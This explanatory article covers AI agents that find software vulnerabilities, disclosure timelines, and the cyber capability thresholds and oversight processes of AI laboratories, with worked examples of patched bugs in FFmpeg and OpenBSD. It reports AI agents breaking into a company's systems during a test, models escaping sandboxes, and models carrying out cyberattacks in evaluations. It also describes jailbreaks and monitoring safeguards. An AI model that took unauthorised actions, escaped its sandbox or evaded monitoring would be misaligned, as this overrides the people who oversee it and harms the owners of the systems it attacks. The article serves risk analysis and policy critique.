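# Cyber risk from AI systems that find software vulnerabilities, and the thresholds AI laboratories set for it

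## What a software vulnerability is and how it gets fixed

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit, such as crash, reveal private data or run a stranger's code. Until recently, people found such flaws by hand or with automated tools whose results an expert had to check. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task on their own, now do this work too. In the survey preprint *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) trace reports of agents finding unknown flaws in real software back to 2024.

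Companies that build AI systems that find vulnerabilities say these systems raise cyber risk, because attackers can use them, but also speed up security work, because the people who maintain software can use them to find the same flaws first. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the improvements that made the company's model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. Officials at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, similarly wrote that AI is "assisting both researchers and adversaries", in a post quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Whether the added risk outweighs the benefit to security depends on which stages of a vulnerability's life AI shortens, and for whom.

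### The life of one flaw

FFmpeg is a free library that encodes and decodes video, and nearly every large service that handles video relies on it. In 2003 it gained code for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into one or more slices. The code kept a table of which slice each part of the picture belonged to, and it reserved one number in that table to mean "this position belongs to no slice". Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice ever reached the reserved number. FFmpeg had a bug, which is any mistake in code, but the bug was harmless and so not yet a vulnerability. After developers reorganised the code in 2010, a video built with an abnormally large number of slices could make the decoder treat an empty position as a real neighbour and write data outside the memory it had reserved. According to Carlini and colleagues, every automated test and every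 human reviewer missed this until 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview, the model they were assessing, found it.

After finding a flaw, the finder has to validate it, usually with a proof that someone can trigger it. For FFmpeg, this is a video file that crashes the decoder. The finder then reports the flaw to the maintainers, the people responsible for the software. Outsiders who report flaws privately, often called white-hat hackers, sometimes earn a reward known as a bug bounty. The maintainers triage the report, which means deciding whether the flaw is real and how much it matters, and then write and test a patch. Daniel Stenberg leads development of cURL, a data-transfer tool built into cars, medical devices and many other products. In KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*, he explains that most of the time usually goes into understanding the problem and agreeing that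 it is one, rather than writing the fix. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

After that, the maintainers release a new version. FFmpeg 8.1, for instance, included fixes for three other flaws from the same search. A release protects users only once they install it. With a library like FFmpeg, this takes an extra step, because other companies build the library into their own products and have to ship the fix themselves. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in software from Google and other companies, called the delay before these companies ship the fix the "upstream patch gap". The patch gap itself is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the systems that need it.

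An attacker can strike at several points along the way:

| Stage | What happens | The attacker's opening |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | A developer writes or changes code and creates the flaw | None until someone finds it |
| Discovered and validated | A finder spots the flaw and proves it real | A hostile finder can attack at once, and no fix exists |
| Reported and repaired | The maintainers work on a patch in private | Anyone else who finds the flaw can still attack |
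| Released | The patch becomes public | The patch itself shows where the flaw was |
| Installed | Operators update their machines | Closed, but only on the updated machines |

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to work on it. An n-day is one that is public or has a fix but survives on machines that nobody has updated. Zero-days are valuable to attackers because no defender is looking for them. Lbath and colleagues cite a measurement in which zero-day attacks went on for 312 days on average before the flaw became public. N-days are easier to find, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and work backwards from the changes to the flaw. In *Policy and Disclosure*, a statement of Project Zero's new rules, Silvanovich (2026) writes that AI has cut the time this takes so much that zero delay between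 patch and attack is now a reasonable, if imperfect, assumption.

### Kinds of flaw, and what an attacker gains

The FFmpeg flaw is a memory-safety bug. Languages such as C and C++ let a program read and write memory by address, with no automatic check that the address belongs to the data it is using. A mistake can therefore make a program write past the end of the space it reserved, or keep using space it has already released. An attacker who controls what ends up in the wrong place may be able to take over the program. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on such bugs partly because most operating systems and browsers are written in these languages. The bugs are also easy to confirm, since a tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program when it touches memory it should not. Newer languages such as Rust check memory use automatically, although programmers can switch the checks off in marked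 sections where the code has to deal directly with hardware.

Many vulnerabilities do not involve memory. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws found by its models also includes login checks that outsiders can skip and database queries they can rewrite.

Fuzzing is the standard automated way to find memory-safety bugs. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs, such as millions of random video files for FFmpeg, and checks for crashes. Random inputs reach some parts of a program far more easily than others. They are unlikely to include a frame with tens of thousands of slices, which may be why years of fuzzing never triggered the flaw from 2010.

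Vulnerabilities differ greatly in what they let attackers do. Some only let them crash a machine, which is called denial of service. For example, a flaw in code that the operating system OpenBSD adopted in 1998 let attackers crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP, the internet's basic transmission protocol. Remote code execution is much worse, because it lets attackers run programs of their choice on a computer they can reach only over a network. Privilege escalation lets someone who already has a limited account on a machine, or controls one limited program, gain the powers of an administrator.

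Designers try to contain such damage with sandboxes, which restrict what a program can access. A browser runs each web page's code in a sandbox, so a hostile page that takes over its part of the browser still cannot read the rest of the disk. A serious attack therefore often needs several vulnerabilities in a row. In one test, Mythos Preview chained four to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

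### Severity ratings, CVE records and the list of exploited flaws

Finders and maintainers rate vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, often with a score out of ten. Two critical entries on Anthropic's dashboard have scores of 9.1 and 9.8. (In OpenAI's safety rules, "Critical" refers instead to a level of model capability.) Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place. These ratings are judgements, and the dashboard lists the model's, an outside security firm's and the maintainer's ratings separately. Silvanovich points out that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do to users but has no bearing on how likely attackers are to discover it.

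A CVE record gives a publicly known vulnerability a common identifier, so that people can tell when they are discussing the same flaw. CISA sponsors the catalogue and a non-profit research centre runs it. The number of records only roughly matches the number of flaws, because maintainers sometimes ship a fix without publishing any notice, and one flaw can have more than one record. For example, Anthropic's dashboard lists a single privilege-escalation flaw in the FreeBSD operating system under two CVE numbers.

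Most vulnerabilities with a CVE record are never used in a known attack. CISA keeps a separate list of those that are, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, the agency adds a vulnerability only if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the real world, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. The catalogue therefore omits vulnerabilities exploited only in attacks that nobody noticed.

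The list began in 2021 as part of a directive that required federal agencies to fix the flaws on it. CISA replaced that directive in June 2026 but kept the list. Agencies now use four criteria: whether the affected system faces the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control it would give the attacker. Agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets all four, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that three are enough. Earlier deadlines had averaged two to three weeks.

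### Coordinated disclosure

People who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maintainers privately and publishing the details after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. This is a compromise between publishing immediately, which helps attackers exploit the flaw, and telling only the maintainers, who may leave it unfixed for years while users remain exposed without knowing it.

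The deadline puts pressure on slow vendors, but it is also meant to help users. Google (2010), which then proposed 60 days, argued that after a certain time users are better off knowing about a critical flaw, since they can at least switch off the affected service or restrict access to it. Google moved to 90 days in 2015. Around the time it revised its rules for 2020, Google's Project Zero found that vendors met the 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it reported, according to Security Magazine. Some finders also wait after a patch comes out before publishing a full technical description, so that users have time to install the patch. Project Zero allowed 30 days for this from 2021, and Anthropic's 2026 policy allowed 45.

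During the private period, attackers who find the flaw can exploit it, so coordinated disclosure makes sense only if two people rarely find the same flaw at about the same time. That assumption had some support, since by one estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite, others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. It looks weaker when many people can use similar models to search the same code. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the private period had ended.

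In November 2026 two prominent finders of vulnerabilities shortened their disclosure timelines. Project Zero dropped its extra 30 days and now publishes on day 90 whether or not a fix exists; the period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Three days later, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that Anthropic would shorten its window to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic's wait after a patch is released falls from 45 days to 30. Its stated reason is that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

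A shorter deadline also has drawbacks. Vendors whom Project Zero consulted warned that an abrupt change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, and that companies which saw no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying, so Project Zero is making the change in steps. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins says more bluntly that the maintainers will burn out and give up. Anthropic concedes that some flaws, for instance in critical infrastructure, cannot be fixed in 30 or 45 days, and promises to agree on a separate timetable for those.

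### Why the work is dual-use

A skill or tool is dual-use if it can serve both harmful and protective ends. Vulnerability research is dual-use in an unusually strict sense, because much of the work is the same for attackers and defenders. Both read the code, suspect a flaw, test for it and produce a proof that it exists. The attacker then turns the proof into an exploit, an input or program that uses the vulnerability to gain something concrete, while the defender turns it into a patch.

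Lbath and colleagues divide the work into four tasks and conclude that three of them (finding a flaw, validating it and checking whether a patch is correct) can help either attackers or defenders, while writing the patch mainly helps defenders. Checking a patch can help attackers because someone who finds that it is incomplete learns of a flaw that others believe is fixed.

After a flaw is found, both attackers and defenders still have work to do. Carlini and colleagues expected that the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told KIOS that finding bugs and "building the weapon" are separate steps in an attack, so a model could in principle be good at one and poor at the other. An attacker can use a working exploit the same day, but a patch has to go through a maintainer and a release, and then every operator who runs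 the software has to install it. Once the patch is public, it also helps attackers find the flaw.

### Before AI

When security researchers first ran fuzzers at large scale, some worried that attackers would use them to find more vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers did. Today fuzzers are a routine part of defence, and the OSS-Fuzz project runs them continually on important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to end up favouring defenders too, after a transition that may be "tumultuous". They work for a company that sells such models. The fuzzing precedent shows only that a tool useful to both sides can come to help defenders more.

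Organisations were slow to install patches long before language models arrived. A patch for software on employees' machines can take more than six months to reach 90% of them, according to research that Lbath and colleagues cite. Even for flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, organisations fully dealt with only 26% in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose to 43 days, according to figures from the telecommunications company Verizon quoted by CyberScoop.

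## The thresholds laboratories set for cyber capability

Organisations install patches slowly, so a model that finds and exploits software flaws could help attackers long before defenders fix them. Some AI laboratories have therefore set capability thresholds beyond which they must add protections. OpenAI has two for cyber capability, High and Critical. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its main safety policy, although it restricts cyber work in practice. Google DeepMind and Meta have also published frameworks, and OpenAI drew partly on Meta's when it chose which risks to track.

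### Three meanings of "attack surface"

A system's attack surface is the set of points at which someone can attack it. For a web server, these include every service that accepts connections from the internet and every account that can log in. Engineers reduce the attack surface by switching off unneeded services.

With AI, the phrase can refer to three different things:

- Attacks on the model itself. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse.
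- Theft of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. A thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring.
- Use of the model's skill against other software. The attack surface is then everyone else's browsers, operating systems and networks.

Cyber thresholds concern a model's skill at attacking other software. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this skill "cybersecurity capabilities" and deals with jailbreaks under "robustness" and theft under "security controls". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) discusses "theft of model weights" and harm that people cause through "product surfaces", the apps and interfaces through which customers reach a model. A jailbreak or a theft gives an attacker the model's skill without the safeguards, so both become more dangerous as the model gets better at hacking.

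### Why cyber gets separate treatment

It is hard to train a model that writes good software but cannot attack it. Anthropic's models improved at patching and exploiting vulnerabilities together. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise reports that the company's upcoming model Astra had advanced in "agentic coding and cybersecurity" together. OpenAI lists filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data as a possible safeguard, but this probably works better for a toxin recipe than for the ability to read code.

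Laboratories cannot refuse every request that would help an attacker, because defenders make many of the same requests. Anthropic therefore checks who is asking. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the company's three tiers of access for security professionals. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software, and Anthropic reviews those applicants together with the US government.

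Anthropic measured the tiers' effect by giving its model Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack challenges, with five attempts at each. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point and four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded. The model's usefulness for an attack therefore depends heavily on the access its developer grants. The test did not measure how easily an attacker could get verified under a false identity.

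### The two pathways to harm

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways a model with advanced cyber skills could cause severe harm. People could misuse it, for example by having it write exploits for flaws that nobody else knows about. The model could also take harmful actions that nobody authorised, such as breaking into a system while working on another task. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

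The two pathways begin at different times. Outsiders can misuse a model only once they have access to it, through a release or a theft, whereas the model can take unauthorised actions as soon as it has tools, which may be during training. A laboratory that waits until just before release to add safeguards therefore leaves the risk of earlier theft or unauthorised actions uncovered.

Misuse and unauthorised actions by the model need different safeguards. To prevent misuse, OpenAI relies on refusals that withstand jailbreaks, monitoring for harmful requests, and limits on access. For unauthorised actions, it wants evidence that the model follows instructions, monitors that can stop it, and restrictions on what it can reach. Giving access only to trusted defenders does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for one of them.

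OpenAI also worries about the second pathway because a model that can work alone for long periods and break out of a sandbox or evade monitoring could undermine the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, for instance, partly depend on the same monitoring.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI tracked cybersecurity in the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023. That version had four grades of risk, from Low to Critical. The April 2025 version keeps only High and Critical because the company had not used the lower grades in practice.

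OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable route from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
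- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can prevent it once it is under way.

Three areas of capability currently qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To count as severe, harm must be far greater than the damage from an ordinary data theft or an attack on a single company. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms.

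OpenAI classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Its two examples are automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets" and automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A hardened target is one that its owner has taken extra steps to protect. The worry at this level is that there would be more attacks of familiar kinds, because a shortage of skilled people now limits their number and automation would loosen that limit.

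A model reaches Critical if it can, "without human intervention", find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits. It also reaches Critical if, given only "a high level desired goal", it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". The worry is that a single person or group could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

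At High, OpenAI requires:

- security controls, mainly so that nobody steals or tampers with the model
- safeguards against misuse, before it releases the model outside the company
- safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model, before it uses the model widely inside the company.

In OpenAI's table of thresholds, cybersecurity is the only category in which reaching High triggers safeguards against the model's own actions. If OpenAI sets the cyber threshold too high, or is slow to recognise that a model has reached it, those safeguards will come late. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the website AI Lab Watch, praises the 2025 version for covering the risk from models used inside the company but expresses moderate worry about the thresholds.

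At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It also commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough for that level. OpenAI itself writes the standards that end the halt, and in April 2025 it had not yet written them. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. When OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached Critical, the framework link in its *Path to Astra* still led to the 2025 version.

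OpenAI can also adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the clause means that OpenAI could weaken the safeguards on its own models because of one careless release by another developer.

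### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model. It tests a version that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with its best harness. Because someone may later build a better harness, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold, but it does not publish those scores in the framework. If the results leave doubt, outside experts or specialist testers can examine the model more closely. The final judgement rests on all the evidence, so a score above the mark does not automatically mean that the model has reached the threshold.

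The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the results and recommends what to do. It then reviews a second report on whether the planned safeguards are good enough. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without waiting for their advice. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. The board can reverse that decision, and the board's safety committee can review it.

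OpenAI can also act before it is sure that a model has reached a threshold. In December 2025, it was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models had improved quickly at a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking puzzle in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In August 2026, it tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical, more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion.

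### The promised revision

OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Three months later it had changed many of its practices, but there was no sign of a new framework. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no revision of the framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

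OpenAI described its new practices on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

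These practices address unauthorised actions earlier than the 2025 framework does, because they apply to frontier models in training and not only to models at the Critical level. They are less clear about who checks OpenAI's judgement. The company now says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment the framework covers.

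In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document that shows how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, sets no threshold for the ability to find or exploit vulnerabilities. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds that could be far deadlier. The third concerns sabotage by AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets, and the fourth concerns systems that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams.

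Anthropic revised the policy three times by the end of May and did not mention a cyber threshold in the summaries it published with those revisions. The threshold changes listed in its August *Risk Report* (2026) concern AI research and biological and chemical weapons.

Cyber skill can still affect Anthropic's assessments indirectly, for example because a model that is good at hacking would have more ways to carry out sabotage. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic cited incidents in which its own models had carried out cyberattacks during tests. But the sabotage threshold depends on how much access and autonomy a system has, so a model could be excellent at finding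 zero-days without reaching it.

Reaching a threshold also has weaker consequences than it used to. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

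Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its closest competitors can make such an argument and it cannot match them. These promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently identifies by how much they could speed up AI research, so hacking skill alone would not bring a model under them. In a later revision, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

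Anthropic has no threshold for cyber capability, though its access tiers show that it takes the risk seriously. Without a threshold, no test result obliges it to add safeguards, and outsiders have no written standard for checking its decisions. Anthropic defends this flexibility by saying that fixed lists of controls for future models have proved "overly rigid". OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports that argument, since the company found that it needed safeguards beyond those in its framework. Even so, the Critical threshold gave OpenAI a reason to announce what Astra could do and explain its response.

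The table compares the two companies' rules. For Anthropic, it shows the sabotage threshold, which is the closest to cyber.

| | Capability | Evidence | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | Automated tests, with expert assessment where needed | Security controls; safeguards before release and before wide internal use | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
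| OpenAI, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | The same | Safeguards during development too; a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate standards | The same |
| Anthropic, sabotage | Has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely | Tests of capability and behaviour, which Anthropic describes in its risk reports | Anthropic reports on the risk and on its monitoring | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve in some cases |

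The board and the trust must approve a risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

### What the wording leaves open

OpenAI's framework does not define "hardened". The word could describe a company network with current updates and good monitoring, or a browser that has several layers of sandboxing and has been fuzzed for years. These differ greatly in how hard they are to attack. The target is "reasonably hardened" for High and "hardened" for Critical, so much of the difference between the two levels depends on the word "reasonably". "Operationally relevant", in the definition of High, is also vague. It presumably excludes flaws that real attackers would have no use for, but OpenAI gives no test for this.

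OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" systems without giving a number. The word could mean many separate products, kinds of product or machines. When OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold, it described expert-led tests on two targets, a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI also used benchmark results. The two successes are strong evidence of skill, and that skill may well carry over to other software, but the tests did not demonstrate it on many systems.

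The phrase "without human intervention" is similarly unclear about which kinds of help are ruled out. A person might choose the target, supply the tools, restart a failed attempt or check the result. OpenAI's definition expressly allows the model to have tools. In its September announcement, the company paraphrased the condition as "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy than a rule against any help.

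OpenAI read the threshold loosely in Astra's case, which favoured caution. It could have postponed the designation by arguing that two targets were not many and that experts had led the tests. The same vague wording would let a less cautious laboratory, or OpenAI under more commercial pressure, conclude that a similar model had not reached the threshold. More exact wording would help outsiders notice such a shift in interpretation, although a threshold based on a fixed number of systems might go out of date as software and models change.

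The required response is just as open to interpretation. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI does not state how much risk may remain or how confident it has to be. For this reason, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a fair description of the standard for safeguards, but it seems too harsh for the procedural parts, because the reports and reviews OpenAI promises are specific enough for someone to check whether they took place.

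### What follows from self-assessment

OpenAI and Anthropic each write their own rules, choose the tests and judge the results. If OpenAI decides a release needs deeper testing, it promises independent evaluation "when available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if its risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, although it says it wants to make such reviews routine. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request an outside review. Anthropic's rules bar reviewers with a financial interest in the company, which matters because many potential reviewers depend on AI laboratories for work.

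Even a careful company may struggle to judge whether its own models have reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling this out for its AI research threshold was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's cyber thresholds involve at least as much judgement.

The laboratories also have a financial interest in whether they judge a model to have crossed a threshold. That designation can delay the model's release and make it more expensive to run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Laboratories may also have an incentive to make the designation, because announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking advertises it to customers who want a capable model.

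Outsiders cannot easily compare models because each laboratory uses its own scale. The sandbox escape by Anthropic's Mythos Preview resembles part of the evidence OpenAI used to rate Astra Critical, but Anthropic has no equivalent grade.

People outside the laboratories can check some of the evidence. During one test, Astra used two zero-days, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers. The maintainers can confirm whether the flaws are real and how serious they are, but they cannot tell from a report how much help the model had, and so whether it found them "without human intervention."

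## How an AI agent finds a vulnerability and proves it

How much help a model needs to find a flaw depends partly on its harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks the results. Anthropic's harness for Mythos Preview is simple. Each agent gets the software, a place to run it and a one-paragraph prompt. Carlini and colleagues describe the prompt as essentially a request to find a security vulnerability.

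### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic first puts the program and its source code in a container, an environment with no connection to the internet or to other systems. An agent can then crash the program as often as necessary without affecting anyone.

Next, the model rates each of the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins or reads raw data from the internet may get a 5 because outsiders can choose its input. Starting with the highest-rated files, the harness assigns one agent to each, since agents that all searched the whole project might find the same bug hundreds of times.

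Each agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for example that the program never checks the length of a certain message. It then runs the program to test this. If the test doesn't confirm the hypothesis, the agent drops or revises it and tries again, sometimes adding debugging code to see what the program is doing. If it finds a bug, it reports it with a proof of concept (an input or short program that triggers the flaw) and steps to reproduce it. Otherwise, it reports that it found none.

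A final agent judges whether the reported bug is real and interesting. This removes real bugs that would affect perhaps one user in a million. People then check the most severe findings before Anthropic sends them to the maintainers. Carlini and colleagues say the model found almost all the flaws without human intervention after the first prompt, but people still chose the software, built the harness and checked the results.

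### Why memory bugs are easier to confirm

A language model can write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist. For memory-safety bugs, AddressSanitizer provides a check that does not depend on the model's judgement. It marks the memory around each block of data as off limits and reports an error if the program touches it. An input that triggers such an error is very strong evidence of a real bug, though the bug may not be serious. After Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 searched Firefox, the company reported 112 such bugs, and all proved real.

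Logic flaws don't trigger such an alarm. If a login page lets someone in without a password, the program may run normally and access only its own memory. The flaw is that the page does something its designers didn't want, so a checker has to know what a login page is for. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes what code does from what its designers wanted, but concede that for logic flaws they can't confirm its findings with near-perfect accuracy. An agent can demonstrate the login without a password, but someone still has to decide whether the designers intended it.

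Even for memory bugs, a crash detector helps only if the agent runs the code. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six general-purpose models could classify single functions as vulnerable or harmless without running them. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless functions. The company behind the test was promoting its own specialised model, which did better. The general-purpose models' false-alarm rates are still plausible, since a function can look dangerous in isolation when code elsewhere makes it safe.

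This may also explain a finding in Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs network services for millions of websites and applications, tested Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. It consistently saw more false positives in projects written in languages such as C and C++, where memory bugs occur, even though a crash can confirm those bugs. Such code has more possible bugs for a model to flag, and each one stays unconfirmed until the agent produces a crash.

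### A worked example from OpenBSD

The crash that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD code from 1998 shows the kind of reasoning involved. When two computers communicate over TCP, each numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. In the original design, the receiver could acknowledge only an unbroken run of bytes from the beginning. An extension called selective acknowledgement (SACK) lets it acknowledge later ranges too, so the sender repeats only the missing bytes. The sender keeps a list of the gaps, called holes.

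If a computer has sent bytes 1 to 5 and the receiver has acknowledged 1, 2 and 5, the list contains one hole, which covers bytes 3 and 4. When another acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD deletes any hole that the newly acknowledged range fills. If that range starts after the highest byte acknowledged so far, OpenBSD also adds a hole at the end of the list for the bytes in between.

OpenBSD's code contained two mistakes. First, it checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. This was usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 4 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 4. Second, when adding a hole, it attached the new hole to the last one on the list, even if it had just deleted the only hole and there was nothing to attach to. The operating system then wrote to an invalid address and crashed.

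According to a comment in the code, a last hole always existed at this point. That assumption seemed safe because, to cause the crash in the example, a range would have to start at or before byte 3, so that OpenBSD deletes the hole, and also after byte 5, so that it adds another. No ordinary number satisfies both conditions.

But TCP's numbers start again at zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock. To decide which of two numbers comes first, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and looked at the sign of the result, which amounts to taking the shorter way round the clock. This works for genuine traffic, where the numbers are always close together.

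On a clock with 16 numbers, from 0 to 15, counting forward from 12 to 3 takes seven steps and counting forward from 3 to 12 takes nine, so OpenBSD's method places 12 before 3. Counting forward from 5 to 12 also takes seven steps, so the method places 12 after 5. A range that starts at 12 meets both conditions, and OpenBSD accepts it because the code doesn't check the start of the range.

OpenBSD (2026) released a patch on 25 March that changes three lines. OpenBSD now ignores ranges that start too early and adds a hole only if there is a last hole to attach it to.

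Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could have used the flaw to crash machines repeatedly and bring down company networks. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, is less alarmed, noting that the project filed the patch as a reliability fix and that such a crash has probably never happened. Both can be right, and the flaw is better evidence of a model's ability to find subtle bugs than of the damage a model can do.

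In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), Niels Provos, who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, describes looking for the flaw with other models and his own harness. An agent using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 identified the bug by reading the code, but its report had no proof because it could not start OpenBSD inside its container. Provos then guided Opus 4.6 by hand. The model first tested the faulty function in isolation, which took seconds, and found that the trigger depended on a difference of two numbers out of 4.3 billion. It then reproduced the crash on a complete OpenBSD system.

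Provos built this progression into his harness, which now tests a single function, then several components together, and then the whole system. Later investigations ran largely without his guidance, but he had to help with at least one full-system proof. His OpenBSD test was easier than Anthropic's search because he already knew which code contained the flaw.

### What a search costs

Anthropic ran its harness on OpenBSD about 1,000 times for under $20,000 in total, or less than $20 per run on average. The runs produced several dozen findings besides the crash. If "several dozen" means 36 to 60, the average cost per finding was at most about $330 to $560.

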